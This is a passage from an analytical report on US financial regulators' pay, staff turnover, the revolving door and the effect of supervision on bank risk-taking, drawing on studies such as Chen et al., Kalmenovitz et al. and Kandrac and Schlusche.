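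Performance pay raised departures by 3.4 to 4.5 per 100 employees a year, equal to 43 to 57 percent of the average departure rate. The increase began immediately, peaked within two years and then declined. About 94 percent of the increase came from people aged 60 or under, so early retirement was not the main cause.

A different reform, in 2004, had a similar effect. The government tied its senior career managers' raises to performance and lifted the ceiling on their pay. Their departures rose by about 40 percent relative to those of managers at agencies outside the new pay system, even though the higher ceiling should have made staying more attractive.

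Chen and colleagues describe the departures as voluntary, but their measure counts everyone who leaves government employment, so it may include people whom agencies pushed out. That group was probably small, because GAO found that the agencies rated less than 3 percent of their employees below satisfactory.

The dates of the reforms are a more serious concern. The study dates the FDIC's reform to 2003, but GAO wrote that the agency had been introducing performance pay since 1998. If the change was gradual, some of the years counted as before the reform already included some performance pay, which makes the estimate for that agency hard to interpret. Because the study covers only nine reforms, a problem at one large agency could affect the overall result. The result for senior managers avoids this problem because it does not depend on when the FDIC changed its rules.

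### Why a reform meant to keep staff drove some away

Employees thinking of leaving compare their job with the best available alternative. Performance pay made the government job less attractive to some and the alternative more attractive to others.

Average pay at the reforming agencies did not change significantly, but salaries became less equal and less predictable. The standard deviation of salaries grew by 26 percent, and both promotions and substantial cuts in real pay became more common. Someone who had been sure of earning $125,000 might now expect either $115,000 or $135,000. The reforms thus reduced the pay stability that helps compensate for regulators' lower salaries.

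Under the FDIC's agreement with its union for 2006 to 2009, the top group of staff received a 5 percent raise each year and the third group 2.4 percent. If those rates lasted ten years, someone always in the top group would end up earning about 28 percent more than someone who started on the same salary but was always in the third group.

Many employees also distrusted the ratings. The rise in departures was concentrated at agencies where more staff said in a government survey that they did not understand what they had to do to earn a given rating. Departures also rose more among people with few colleagues doing the same job in the same office, whose supervisors had fewer people to compare them with. Examiners' work is particularly hard to rate, since its best result may be that a bank does not fail.

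Staff also produced more work that outside employers could see. In data from three of the later reforms, the number of new rules each rule-writer worked on rose by about 75 percent. Working on more rules strengthens a lawyer's application to a bank or law firm. Staff who left after the reforms had starting base salaries 53 percent higher than those of comparable people who left other agencies, and their total pay was 69 percent higher. Some of this gap may reflect who left, because if the reforms prompted the most employable people to go, leavers' average pay would rise even if nobody's prospects had improved.

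The study's pay data also measure the pay gap more directly than comparisons between different groups of workers do. The 904 leavers whose careers the researchers could trace earned about $135,000 in their last government job, in 2023 dollars. Their first job afterwards paid about $206,000, or nearly $300,000 with bonuses and other extras. That total is 2.2 times their government pay, close to Schwarcz's estimate of two to one. The ratio probably overstates the gap for regulators in general, because people with good offers are more likely to leave. The private-sector pay figures are also estimates based on job title, employer and location.

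The people who stayed seem to have been more committed to public service. Departures rose most among staff who had joined during a recession, when private jobs were scarce, and among those who had given up little pay to join. Departures did not clearly rise among people who had accepted a large pay cut, although the sample for that comparison was small. This pattern fits poorly with Bond and Glode's assumption that everyone values public service equally.

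It is less clear whether the agencies lost their most skilled people. Chen and colleagues conclude that regulators with more lucrative outside options left. But departures rose more than twice as much among staff whose earlier pay had been low for their experience and education as among those whose pay had been high. If earlier pay reflected ability at all, many of those who left were not the most able. The number of rules someone drafts is also a poor measure of whether they can judge a bank's pricing model. The reforms could have widened the expertise gap, narrowed it or had no effect on it.

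### The level of pay and the structure of pay

The reforms changed how agencies divided roughly the same amount of money, so the rise in departures is not evidence against paying regulators more. Chen and colleagues used a mathematical model of the senior managers' choices to separate the effect of tying pay to performance from the effect of raising the pay ceiling. In the model, a 1 percent increase in the weight on performance raises effort by 0.11 percent and departures by 0.8 percent. A 1 percent increase in the pay ceiling cuts departures by 1.0 percent and barely affects effort (0.02 percent).

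An agency could therefore combine the two changes. If their effects stay proportional for larger changes, raising the weight on performance by 10 percent and the ceiling by 8 percent would leave departures unchanged and raise effort by about 1.3 percent. The gain is small, and the estimate comes from a model of general managers, who may respond differently from bank examiners.

Earlier research focused on the level of pay. Chen and colleagues group Kalmenovitz's *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (2021), which studies incentives inside the SEC, with the Mexican wage experiment as work that links performance to how much people earn. Higher pay may therefore improve a regulator's work, even if making the same pay riskier leads some people to leave.

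In *Pay for Regulator Performance*, the law professors Todd Henderson and Frederick Tung propose a much stronger form of performance pay: linking a bank examiner's pay to the value of the bank's own debt and shares. An examiner who let a bank take reckless risks would lose money along with its investors. Debt matters in this scheme because shareholders can gain from a risky bet that succeeds, while lenders mostly stand to lose if it fails.

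One objection is that the value of a bank's securities depends on interest rates, the wider economy and other things an examiner cannot control. Performance pay drove out more staff where ratings were noisier, and a market price would be noisier than most ratings. The scheme could also reward examiners for keeping quiet about hidden losses, since exposing one may lower the price of the bank's shares and bonds, and with it the examiner's pay. Delaying the payout for several years would reduce this problem, because most hidden losses eventually become known, but it would make the pay even less certain. Finally, the scheme would give examiners a financial interest in the banks they oversee, which conflict-of-interest rules exist to prevent.

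### Paying for technical experts

FIRREA covers whole agencies, but for scarce technical skills the government has mostly relied on exceptions for individual posts. Critical position pay, which Congress created in 1990, lets an agency pay more than the normal salary for a post that needs an extremely high level of expertise. The agency must show that the post is critical to an important mission and that it needs the extra pay to recruit or keep someone exceptionally well qualified.

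Agencies have hardly used critical position pay authority. The law allows it for up to 800 posts across the government. In 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had authorized 65, and agencies reported paying only 25 people this way, according to OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026). OPM blames some of its own rules, which required agencies to prove undefined "exceptional" or "rare" circumstances before they could pay the higher rates.

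A new regulation removed those tests in August 2026. Agencies with approval for a post can now pay up to $253,100, and OPM's director can allow more without the president's approval (Kupor, 2026, *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*). An agency must still give evidence that it has had trouble recruiting and that other kinds of extra pay would not solve the problem. The higher salary is also temporary, and OPM reviews it every year. Employees who were told this in advance cannot appeal if the agency cuts it. A specialist who leaves a secure private job for one of these posts therefore takes on some of the uncertainty that drove regulators out under performance pay.

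The largest use of the authority so far is to staff national security investments in areas such as critical minerals. In May 2026 the president approved up to 400 posts for investment, engineering, financial and legal professionals to run these investments, at salaries of up to $400,000, according to OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026). Once filled, these posts could take up half of the 800 places. OPM estimates that paying all 400 people the maximum would cost $58.8 million a year more than paying them $253,100 each. The government could probably also fund such salaries for a few dozen experts in derivatives or AI if it gave hiring them the same priority.

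The US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025, aims to recruit younger technologists. MeriTalk reported a target of about 1,000 people on two-year terms, at $150,000 to $200,000 a year. That target was ambitious, since an earlier drive to hire AI specialists had brought in around 250 people in a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. By June 2026 the program had hired roughly 200 people, and FedScoop described its first cohort as only halfway to its initial hiring goal.

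Low pay does not seem to be the main reason for the slow start. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood 2026), a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, reports that more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. Expressing interest takes little effort, and many of these people may have been unqualified, but the government needed only about 3 percent of them. Slow hiring may be a bigger obstacle. OPM already lets agencies skip many of the usual steps when they hire technical AI staff.

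Tech Force's two-year term would be a problem if agencies relied on the program for supervision, because recruits would leave before finishing the FDIC's three-year training for examiners. The program suits work that uses skills people already have, such as building software or testing a model.

Mahmood proposes a further exception, "Highly Qualified AI Experts", modeled on a program that lets the Pentagon hire experts outside the normal rules and pay them above the usual range. Agency heads or their chief AI officers could hire up to 20 people this way. Mahmood also wants a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs.

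| Arrangement | Pay limit | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical position pay | $253,100, or more with approval from OPM's director | 25 people in 2025; rules loosened in August 2026 | OPM and Kupor |
| Critical pay for national security investment staff | $400,000 | Up to 400 posts approved in May 2026 | OPM |
| US Tech Force | $150,000 to $200,000 expected | Roughly 200 hired by June 2026 | MeriTalk and OPM |
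| Highly Qualified AI Experts | No figure; pay above the usual range | Proposed in March 2026 | Mahmood |

Some of these arrangements could bring in expertise but weaken the formal separation between officials and industry. Tech Force recruits can take leave from a private employer, work full time for the government and keep their deferred compensation, which may include shares they have not yet received. OPM plans to offer the same terms to the investment staff. This makes government work affordable for people who would otherwise lose a large part of their pay. The continuing tie to an employer matters little if the recruit is modernizing a benefits website, but an examiner who expected to return to a bank, and whose wealth depended on its share price, would have an obvious reason to go easy on it. An agency that oversees companies would need to exclude those companies' employees from such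 a scheme or keep them away from decisions about their own employer.

### Attempts to cut regulators' pay

Politicians can also reduce what regulators earn. Rogelberg (2026) reported in September that President Trump's budget proposal for 2027 includes no raise for most civilian federal workers. If private pay keeps rising, a freeze would widen the pay gap for regulators still on the General Schedule.

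In 2025, the Senate Banking Committee proposed a new pay scale for Federal Reserve employees who do not work on monetary policy, including bank supervisors. The scale would have been set at 70 percent of the FDIC's. The committee expected this to save $1.4 billion, according to *One Big Beautiful Bill*, a summary of its part of that year's tax and spending bill.

The committee said the new salaries would roughly match Treasury Department salaries. If so, the FDIC was paying about 43 percent more than the Treasury (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43), a rough measure of how far special pay authority had raised bank regulators' pay above ordinary federal pay. Supporters of the cut could see the difference as wasted money. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee argued in a fact sheet that the cut would push staff to leave and put "fewer cops on the Wall Street beat".

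Both sides were guessing about the effect on supervision. In the model of senior managers, a lower pay ceiling increases departures, which supports the Democrats' prediction. But a cut of this size is far outside the range Chen and colleagues studied. The cut would also have undermined the comparability that FIRREA was meant to create, because an experienced examiner at the Federal Reserve could have moved to the FDIC and earned over 40 percent more for similar work.

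The Senate's parliamentarian, who interprets its rules, blocked the proposal, as Bloomberg Law's *Cuts to Fed Salaries, CFPB Funds Blocked From Trump Tax Bill* reported on June 20, 2025, and the cut did not become law. Republicans were using a fast-track process that only covers measures aimed primarily at taxes and spending, and the parliamentarian ruled that the cut fell outside it, according to American Banker's *Cuts to Fed staff pay, CFPB funds blocked from tax bill*. The ruling was not about whether the supervisors were worth their salaries. Congress could still pass the same cut as an ordinary bill, but it would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

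## Who leaves regulators, and does leaving for industry weaken them?

US financial regulators lost far more people in 2025 than in an ordinary year, mostly through government programs to shrink the workforce. In ordinary years, job offers from industry are a bigger reason for leaving. Officials who hope for such an offer might treat firms differently long before they leave, but researchers disagree about whether this hope makes them more lenient or stricter.

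### Turnover in ordinary years

Few people left the SEC in the two years before the cuts. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) counts 312 departures between January 2023 and October 2024. That is about 170 a year, or 3.5 percent of a workforce of roughly 4,900. The average in Chen and colleagues' study of performance pay was higher, at about 8 departures per 100 employees a year.

Neither figure shows how many people went to industry. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) estimates this from the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for a federal or state bank regulator. In a typical year outside recessions, about 3.5 percent of those who were working moved from a regulator to the private sector in the 1990s, and about 3 percent did in the 2000s. Those who were working included people who had already left regulation, so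 the rate among serving regulators was higher. Moves between regulators and the private sector, in both directions combined, were less than half as common as job changes within the private sector.

Regulators lose the most people when banks are doing well. Between 1988 and 2006, the share of their staff moving to the private sector fell by about 1.35 percentage points around recessions, a large drop from the usual 3 to 3.5 percent. This supports Bond and Glode's prediction that financial booms make it harder for regulators to compete for staff.

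People also stay at bank regulators for less time than they used to. About 88 percent of those who joined in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who joined two decades later. People with more education left sooner. Part of the change may arise because the data come from CVs, and someone who spent a year at the FDIC in 1988 might not list it 25 years later. About 60 percent of the profiles belong to people who worked at the Federal Reserve, where many employees never supervise a bank.

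### The departures of 2025 and 2026

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, 871 people left the SEC, about 18 percent of its staff. GAO found that 430 of them took early retirement or a buyout, and 169 took the government's deferred resignation offer, which gave them paid leave until the end of September. The other 272 left without an incentive. The incentive programs explain why so many left at once, though some of the 599 people who used them may have had a better-paid job waiting.

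Those 272 departures still exceeded the usual number by about 100. Pay is one possible reason, and another is that the SEC ended routine telework that year. Seven of the 61 employees GAO interviewed were considering leaving or expected colleagues to leave, partly because of that change. GAO did not choose a representative sample, so the interviews cannot show how common such views were.

At the FDIC, nearly 8 percent of the staff left without an incentive, close to the average in Chen and colleagues' data. The agency's inspector general had listed examiner attrition among its top challenges a year before the cuts, according to Reg Report's *Report finds workplace environment (in wake of sexual harassment charges), examiner attrition* (2024).

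The OCC expects its staff to fall 24 percent, from the equivalent of 3,618 full-time employees in fiscal 2024 to 2,767 in 2026, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*. About two-thirds of its employees are examiners, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's Financial Statements* (2026). Fees from banks supply about 94 percent of the OCC's funding, so Congress did not force this cut by withholding money. The agency plans to collect almost 10 percent less from banks in 2026 than in 2025.

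More OCC staff may leave. In June 2026 the agency announced another round of buyouts to reduce the need for layoffs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Preparing for New Round of Job Cuts as Top Officials Depart* (2026).

The Federal Reserve plans to cut its supervision and regulation division in Washington from about 500 people to 350 by the end of 2026. Banking Dive reported that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wanted to make as many of the cuts as possible through attrition, retirements and buyouts.

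Managers at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) planned to dismiss about 88 percent of the staff, including 90 percent of the supervision division, according to Mondaq's *GAO Issues Initial Report Addressing CFPB Reorganization and Downsizing Efforts*. Courts halted the dismissals. But the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026) found that managers had also ordered staff to stop work, and that for a time staff did no supervision or enforcement. A turnover rate would not reflect this lost work, since the examiners were still employees.

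| Regulator | Loss of staff | Main cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | 18 percent in fiscal 2025 | Buyouts, early retirement and deferred resignation | GAO |
| FDIC | 20 percent in 2025 | Deferred resignation, early retirement and buyouts | FDIC Office of Inspector General |
| OCC | 24 percent expected from fiscal 2024 to 2026 | Workforce cuts, including buyouts | OCC and Bloomberg Law |
| Federal Reserve supervision division in Washington | 30 percent planned by the end of 2026 | Attrition, retirement and buyouts | Banking Dive |
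| CFPB | 88 percent planned | Layoffs, which courts halted | Mondaq and Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General |

Buyouts and early retirement tend to remove the most experienced people. The SEC found that employees with 20 or more years of service were overrepresented among those who took its offers, partly because more of them could retire early. Banking Dive, reporting on the inspector general's 2025 findings at the FDIC, said the head of the division that examines banks for safety and the directors of the three largest regional offices were all due to retire within a year. Another 797 employees, 17 percent of those who remained, could retire in 2026.

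A smaller staff can still give each bank as much attention, since the number of banks is also falling. The FDIC told its inspector general that it would still have enough examiners for the full examinations that the law requires. But it also reduced the work, so banks with assets of $10 billion to $30 billion will have fewer dedicated examiners and fewer reviews of particular topics, and most banks with $350 million to $3 billion will have consumer compliance examinations less often.

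### Two accounts of the revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate. One fear is that an examiner who hopes to work for a bank will overlook its problems to win favor. Lucca and colleagues call this the "quid pro quo" view.

In the other account, called "regulatory schooling", banks hire former regulators for their knowledge, so an ambitious examiner would do best to become an expert and perhaps to gain a reputation for strictness. This could also have a drawback, because officials whose future pay depends on knowing the rules have a reason to prefer complicated ones.

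If banks reward lenient regulators with jobs, fewer regulators should move to industry when enforcement is heavy. If banks hire regulators for their expertise, more should move, because heavy enforcement makes knowledge of the rules more valuable. Lucca and colleagues compared moves with the number of severe actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, in each state and year. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was heavier, and the pattern held when they compared different states in the same year.

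This is only weak evidence for the schooling account, because the study does not link individuals to decisions. A bank under a cease-and-desist order needs people who know how to deal with the regulator, but it might hire the examiners who had been easiest on it. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve" and say it cannot rule out distortions at a more detailed level.

### Are strict officials more employable?

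Individual lawyers are easier to study because court records show what they did. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) examined SEC lawyers who brought civil cases over accounting misrepresentation. An early version covered 336 lawyers and cases from 1990 to 2007, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012). Lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC had tended to be more aggressive. They were more inclined to refer cases to the Justice Department or name chief executives as defendants.

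The study covers only cases that reached court. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, objected in the New York Times article *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* that former SEC employees often contact current ones long before an investigation reaches court. If a lawyer drops a weak-looking case as a favor to a future employer, the case never enters the data.

The finding also does not show that the prospect of a private job made anyone stricter. Able lawyers may win more in court and receive more job offers, even if they never think about those offers while at the SEC. And lawyers can show their skill to future employers in court, whereas bank examiners do most of their work in confidence, so examiners may gain less from being strict.

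*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) used executives' employment histories from 2001 to 2015 to study financial firms that hired former regulators. It measured each firm's risk by the volatility of its share price, excluding movements shared with the market. In the quarter after a firm hired a former regulator, this volatility was lower by about 7.5 percent of its average, after accounting for recent regulatory actions and other influences. Firms also borrowed less relative to their size, partly by paying lower dividends, so investors had a reason to consider them safer.

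Hiring executives without regulatory experience, or from an agency that did not regulate the firm, had no such effect. Shive and Forster also found little sign that agencies took less action against a firm, or fined it less, in the two years before and after it hired one of their former officials.

These results fit the schooling account better than the quid pro quo account. But the new executives may not have caused the drop in risk. A firm that has already decided to take less risk may hire a former regulator to help, and its regulator may have pressed it to do both. Shive and Forster also had data only on public enforcement, so they would miss a favor such as a bank examiner leaving a criticism out of a confidential report. They conclude that if officials are trading leniency for jobs, the practice is "not flagrant".

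### A test from a salary threshold

All three studies start from people who left government. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) instead uses federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021 to study people still in government. It relies on a law that makes senior officials less useful to industry for a year after they leave. During that year, they may not contact their former agency about any matter on behalf of a new employer or client, or represent or advise foreign entities. A former SEC lawyer under this ban could not argue a client's case before the SEC, but could still advise colleagues behind the scenes.

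The law defines most of these senior officials by salary. The ban applies to anyone whose basic pay, excluding bonuses and locality pay, is at least 86.5 percent of level II of the Executive Schedule. In 2021 that threshold was $172,400. An official paid slightly less is not covered and can contact the agency the day after leaving.

If officials did not care about future jobs, the number of people at each salary should change smoothly across the threshold. If they do care, some will stay just under it. Kalmenovitz and colleagues therefore measured

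bunching = (people just below the threshold) − (people expected there from the rest of the salary distribution).

If the wider pattern suggests that 100 people should earn just under $172,400 and 150 do, the extra 50 are probably avoiding the ban.

The study found significant bunching at 33 agencies, including the SEC, the FDIC and the CFTC. It estimates that 49 percent of regulators at the affected agencies (presumably only those whose pay could reach the threshold) responded to the ban, giving up an average of $6,400 to stay below the threshold. That is less than 4 percent of a salary at the threshold, so a large raise would probably still persuade most people to cross it.

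SEC staff were exempt from the ban until 2013, and their salaries showed significant bunching only from 2014 onward. This timing is hard to reconcile with other explanations, such as a habit of setting salaries at certain levels.

The SEC's change worsened job prospects in industry for lawyers above the threshold, who became subject to the ban, but not for those below it. Enforcement activity rose among the lawyers above the threshold, which suggests that the prospect of a private job had been making them more lenient, contrary to the schooling account.

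The result is stronger evidence about incentives than the earlier studies, because a change in the law altered the officials' prospects. But some of the lawyers most interested in private work may have left or kept their salaries below the threshold, which would leave a more committed group above it. The number of enforcement actions is also a poor measure of their quality, because a lawyer with no private job in view might open many small cases while one who wants to impress a law firm might spend years on a difficult one.

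Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that agencies with bunching imposed 8.9 fewer rules than agencies without it, and that their rules required 2.1 million fewer hours of paperwork a month. This comparison is weaker, because agencies differ in what they regulate and how many rules they need.

The findings about SEC lawyers can both be true. Lawyers who later defend companies may be unusually forceful in court, even if the hope of a private job makes lawyers in general pursue fewer cases. Anyone choosing a policy would need to know which effect matters for the work in question. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) similarly argues against treating the revolving door as a single practice. None of the four studies directly observes how individual bank examiners treat banks that might hire them.

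### What the restrictions cost

A ban on contacting a former agency insulates regulators from industry by making officials less valuable to the firms they oversee. Because this ban applies only above a salary threshold, it also gives good officials a reason to avoid promotion. Officials who ended up just below the threshold had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues earlier in their careers. As they approached it, they accepted fewer promotions and their pay rose more slowly. An agency may therefore have trouble filling senior posts with some of its best people.

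This problem is greatest at agencies with special pay authority. The highest base pay on the General Schedule is below the threshold, so an ordinary federal lawyer or economist cannot reach it. A financial regulator that raises base salaries to compete with banks moves more of its staff toward the threshold, and some of them will value the raise less because the ban comes with it. Paying bonuses instead would avoid this, since bonuses do not count toward the threshold.

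Congressional aides responded to a similar rule in the same way. A 2007 law barred former aides from lobbying their old employers for a year if they had earned at least 75 percent of a member's salary. Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* that aides then kept their pay below that level. Defining senior staff by their duties would make such rules harder to avoid, though agencies would have to decide which duties count.

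Restrictions can also discourage people from joining the government in the first place. Bond and Glode count useful training among the attractions of regulatory work, and training is worth less to someone who cannot fully use it afterwards. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a mathematical model to estimate the size of this effect:

- Extending the ban from one year to two would reduce leniency by 0.5 percent and the supply of people willing to work for the government by 0.13 percent.
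- Abolishing the ban would increase recruitment by 0.2 percent and leniency by 1.7 percent.

The effects are small partly because officials can avoid the ban by staying under the threshold. The estimates also differ between versions of the model. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of the same research, reports that abolishing the restrictions would increase leniency by almost 3 percent and the labor supply by only 0.07 percent. Both versions suggest that a modest ban deters few recruits overall. It could deter more derivatives specialists, for whom prospects in industry are a larger part of the reason to take the job.

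More direct evidence that restrictions on later work affect recruitment comes from elected office. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compared US states that adopted laws at different times restricting former legislators' work for private interests. Fewer new candidates entered politics where these laws applied. Legislators face elections and do very different work from examiners, so the size of the effect may not be the same for examiners.

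### Knowledge that leaves with an examiner

Turnover costs a regulator knowledge even if no official is ever lenient. The amount depends on how long the work takes to learn. Suppose an agency replaces everyone who leaves with a beginner, and a share *q* of its staff leaves each year regardless of experience. In the long run, the share of staff with at least three years' service is

(1 − *q*)³.

At the SEC's earlier turnover rate of 3.5 percent, 90 percent of staff would have at least three years' service, which is how long the FDIC takes to train an examiner. The share would be 78 percent at 8 percent turnover, and 55 percent if losses like those of 2025 continued every year. The agencies did not replace most of the people who left in 2025, so they had fewer beginners than this calculation implies, but also fewer staff in total.

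Even a fully trained replacement lacks the "soft information" about a particular firm that Hirtle and Kovner describe. A new examiner can read a bank's past ratings, but may not know which manager plays down bad news or which promised fix the bank has already postponed twice.

Agencies also fail to record what they could write down. GAO found that the FDIC had no central system for tracking examiners' recommendations to banks, a weakness the FDIC Office of Inspector General cites in its 2026 report. Of the 299 SEC employees who review companies' disclosures, 27 left between February and August 2025. Those who remained were working with "inconsistent documentation", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Staff Cuts Threaten Company Filing Reviews, Watchdog Says* (2025).

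More than half of the 61 SEC employees whom GAO interviewed said the people who left had unique knowledge or specialized expertise. One described "single points of failure", meaning subjects that only one person understood. The division that oversees investment funds reported losing expertise in the main law governing them, the Investment Company Act of 1940. Some of those who left had little time to pass on what they knew, and one employee said colleagues who took deferred resignation were gone within seven days.

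An agency's overall departure rate can hide much heavier losses in some teams. About a third of the OCC's staff were due to leave, but sources quoted in Risk.net's *How staff exodus could leave the OCC high and dry* said some teams were losing well over two-thirds. If one of those teams is the only one that understands a certain kind of bank or model, the agency cannot replace the lost staff with general examiners from elsewhere.

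Rebuilding a supervisory staff is slow. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who used to lead its supervision, said the Fed had needed nearly a decade to build up its supervisory staff (Free Malaysia Today, *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount*, 2025). Barr was arguing against the planned cuts, but his estimate is plausible because the Fed has to recruit people, train them and give them time to learn about individual banks.

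An agency loses more when an examiner leaves for a bank it oversees than when the examiner retires. In both cases the agency loses knowledge of the bank, but a bank that hires the examiner also learns how the agency chooses what to inspect and which answers satisfy it. Shive and Forster's results suggest that this kind of knowledge is valuable, because risk fell only after firms hired people from an agency that regulated them. A bank can use it to fix its weaknesses before an examination or to make them harder to find.

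## Do firms take more risk when supervisors are fewer or less expert?

Banks take more risk when they have fewer supervisors, according to studies of events that changed the amount of supervision for reasons unrelated to the banks. There is less evidence that examiners' skill matters, and none of these studies tests whether paying examiners more makes banks safer.

Regulators normally send more staff to the banks that worry them, so a simple comparison could show that closely supervised banks fail more often, even if supervision makes each of them safer. Researchers therefore look for events that change supervision for reasons unrelated to the banks' risk.

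### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised the country's savings and loan associations. In September 1983, the bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas, giving its staff short notice and meager relocation packages. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned, including the chief. Almost all who remained were clerks or junior assistants. Two field agents split the region, which had almost 500 associations across 550,000 square miles. Later in the decade, three associations per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

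Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment, an event that affects some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to their behavior. The details and figures here come from an earlier version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018).

Texas politicians had sought the move to Dallas since the 1950s, and it went ahead once Arkansas had lost influence in Congress. The official reason was that Dallas had better flights. The condition of the region's associations played no part in the decision. The rules did not change with the move, and the federally chartered associations in the study faced almost identical rules across the country. Kandrac and Schlusche could therefore compare changes in this region with changes elsewhere and attribute the difference to supervision.

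The people who resigned were supervisors, who worked for the regional bank. They used their judgment to assess the quality of an association's loans and managers, and they pressed its board to fix problems. Examiners, who worked for the Home Loan Bank Board in Washington, mostly checked the books for technical compliance. The move also disrupted the examiners' work. Examinations per association fell 28 percent, while the national average held steady, and most of the remaining examinations took part of a day instead of several days.

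Congress had recently allowed savings and loans to expand into commercial property and land development, which were riskier than home mortgages. After the move, savings and loans in the region increased the share of their assets in these investments by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than those elsewhere. By the end of 1985, the difference was over 7 points. They also grew 15 to 21 percent more than savings and loans in other regions.

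These associations looked slightly safer on paper because their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percent of assets relative to other associations. But the rise came from items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which could not absorb losses. Without those items, capital fell by about 1 percent of assets, a large drop when the industry's average was about 3.5 percent.

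Kandrac and Schlusche estimated how many more associations failed by measuring how much each kind of risk raised the odds of failure in other regions and applying the results to the extra risk in this one. They found that the extra risk raised the odds of failure by 30 percent. About 26 percent of associations elsewhere failed, so the higher odds imply a failure rate of about 31 percent, or roughly 24 additional failures. The estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund was about $5.4 billion. These estimates assume that a given amount of risky lending was as dangerous in this region as elsewhere.

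Supervisors in the region also seem to have closed failing associations later. Associations that failed there were about three times as likely as those that failed elsewhere to have been below the required capital level a year earlier. Resolving them also cost more, by at least 30 percent of their assets.

Risky lending also rose in Arkansas compared with neighboring Missouri, though neither state depended much on oil, so the falling oil prices that hurt Texas and Louisiana are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The study also compared the associations with commercial banks in the region that were similar in size, funding and type of lending but had different supervisors. Those banks did not increase their risky lending.

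In early 1986 the other regional banks lent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week campaign in the region. Examinations more than tripled from their 1985 level, and the extra risk-taking stopped growing. The visiting staff had no "soft information" about individual associations, so experienced staff can apparently restrain a firm they do not know. But oil prices collapsed in the same months, which would have made property lending in Texas less attractive anyway.

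The experiment can't separate the effect of having fewer supervisors from the effect of having less expert ones, because numbers and expertise fell together. In the year after the move, the region's share of trainee examiners was about twice the national average. The loss was also far more severe than an ordinary staffing cut, and the firms had little capital and had just gained permission to take new risks. So the FDIC's staff losses of 2025 would probably have a much smaller effect on the banks it oversees.

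### Extra attention and distant offices

Smaller differences in supervision matter too. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) used records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spent their time. The Fed divides the country into twelve districts, and supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each, even after accounting for size, complexity and risk. A bank with $40 billion in assets might be the largest in its district, while an otherwise identical bank is the tenth largest in another. The first gets more attention only because the other banks in its district are smaller.

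The top-ranked banks' loans were less risky than those of similar lower-ranked banks. Their results were less volatile and worsened less when the industry did badly, but the banks did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. However, Hirtle and colleagues reported in a 2016 summary that these banks' shares were less risky and had correspondingly lower returns.

This study is mainly about the hours supervisors spend. A district may also assign its best supervisors to its largest banks. Part of the effect would then come from their skill, and time records alone are not enough to determine how much.

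Distance can also weaken supervision. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) studied what happened when a US bank regulator closed field offices. Banks that those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their capital and lent more than similar banks in the same place at the same time. According to a 2017 summary by Gopalan and colleagues, the effects were stronger where the closure lengthened the drive between bank and supervisor. They attribute this to the difficulty of collecting soft information from far away.

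Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, also found that banks lent more and took more risk after regulatory offices closed. The affected banks had larger loan losses and failed more often during the 2008–09 financial crisis. According to the study, nearby supervisors made banks recognize losses sooner, restricted large payouts and gave advice that improved returns for the risk taken.

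Gopalan and colleagues conclude that the benefits of local supervision outweigh any conflicts of interest that arise when supervisors stay close to a bank and adopt its views. An agency that rotates its staff to prevent capture may therefore lose some of those benefits, although moving an official to another bank is different from closing an office.

### Judgment, strictness and skill

Newer research looks at the ratings that examiners assign. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, studied 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023. They used earlier ratings, financial reports and market data to predict each new rating, and then calculated

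deviation = actual rating − predicted rating.

Since 1 is the best rating, a positive deviation means the examiner was tougher than the data implied. The prediction accounted for 70 to 80 percent of the variation in ratings. The rest reflects the examiner's private information, judgment or bias.

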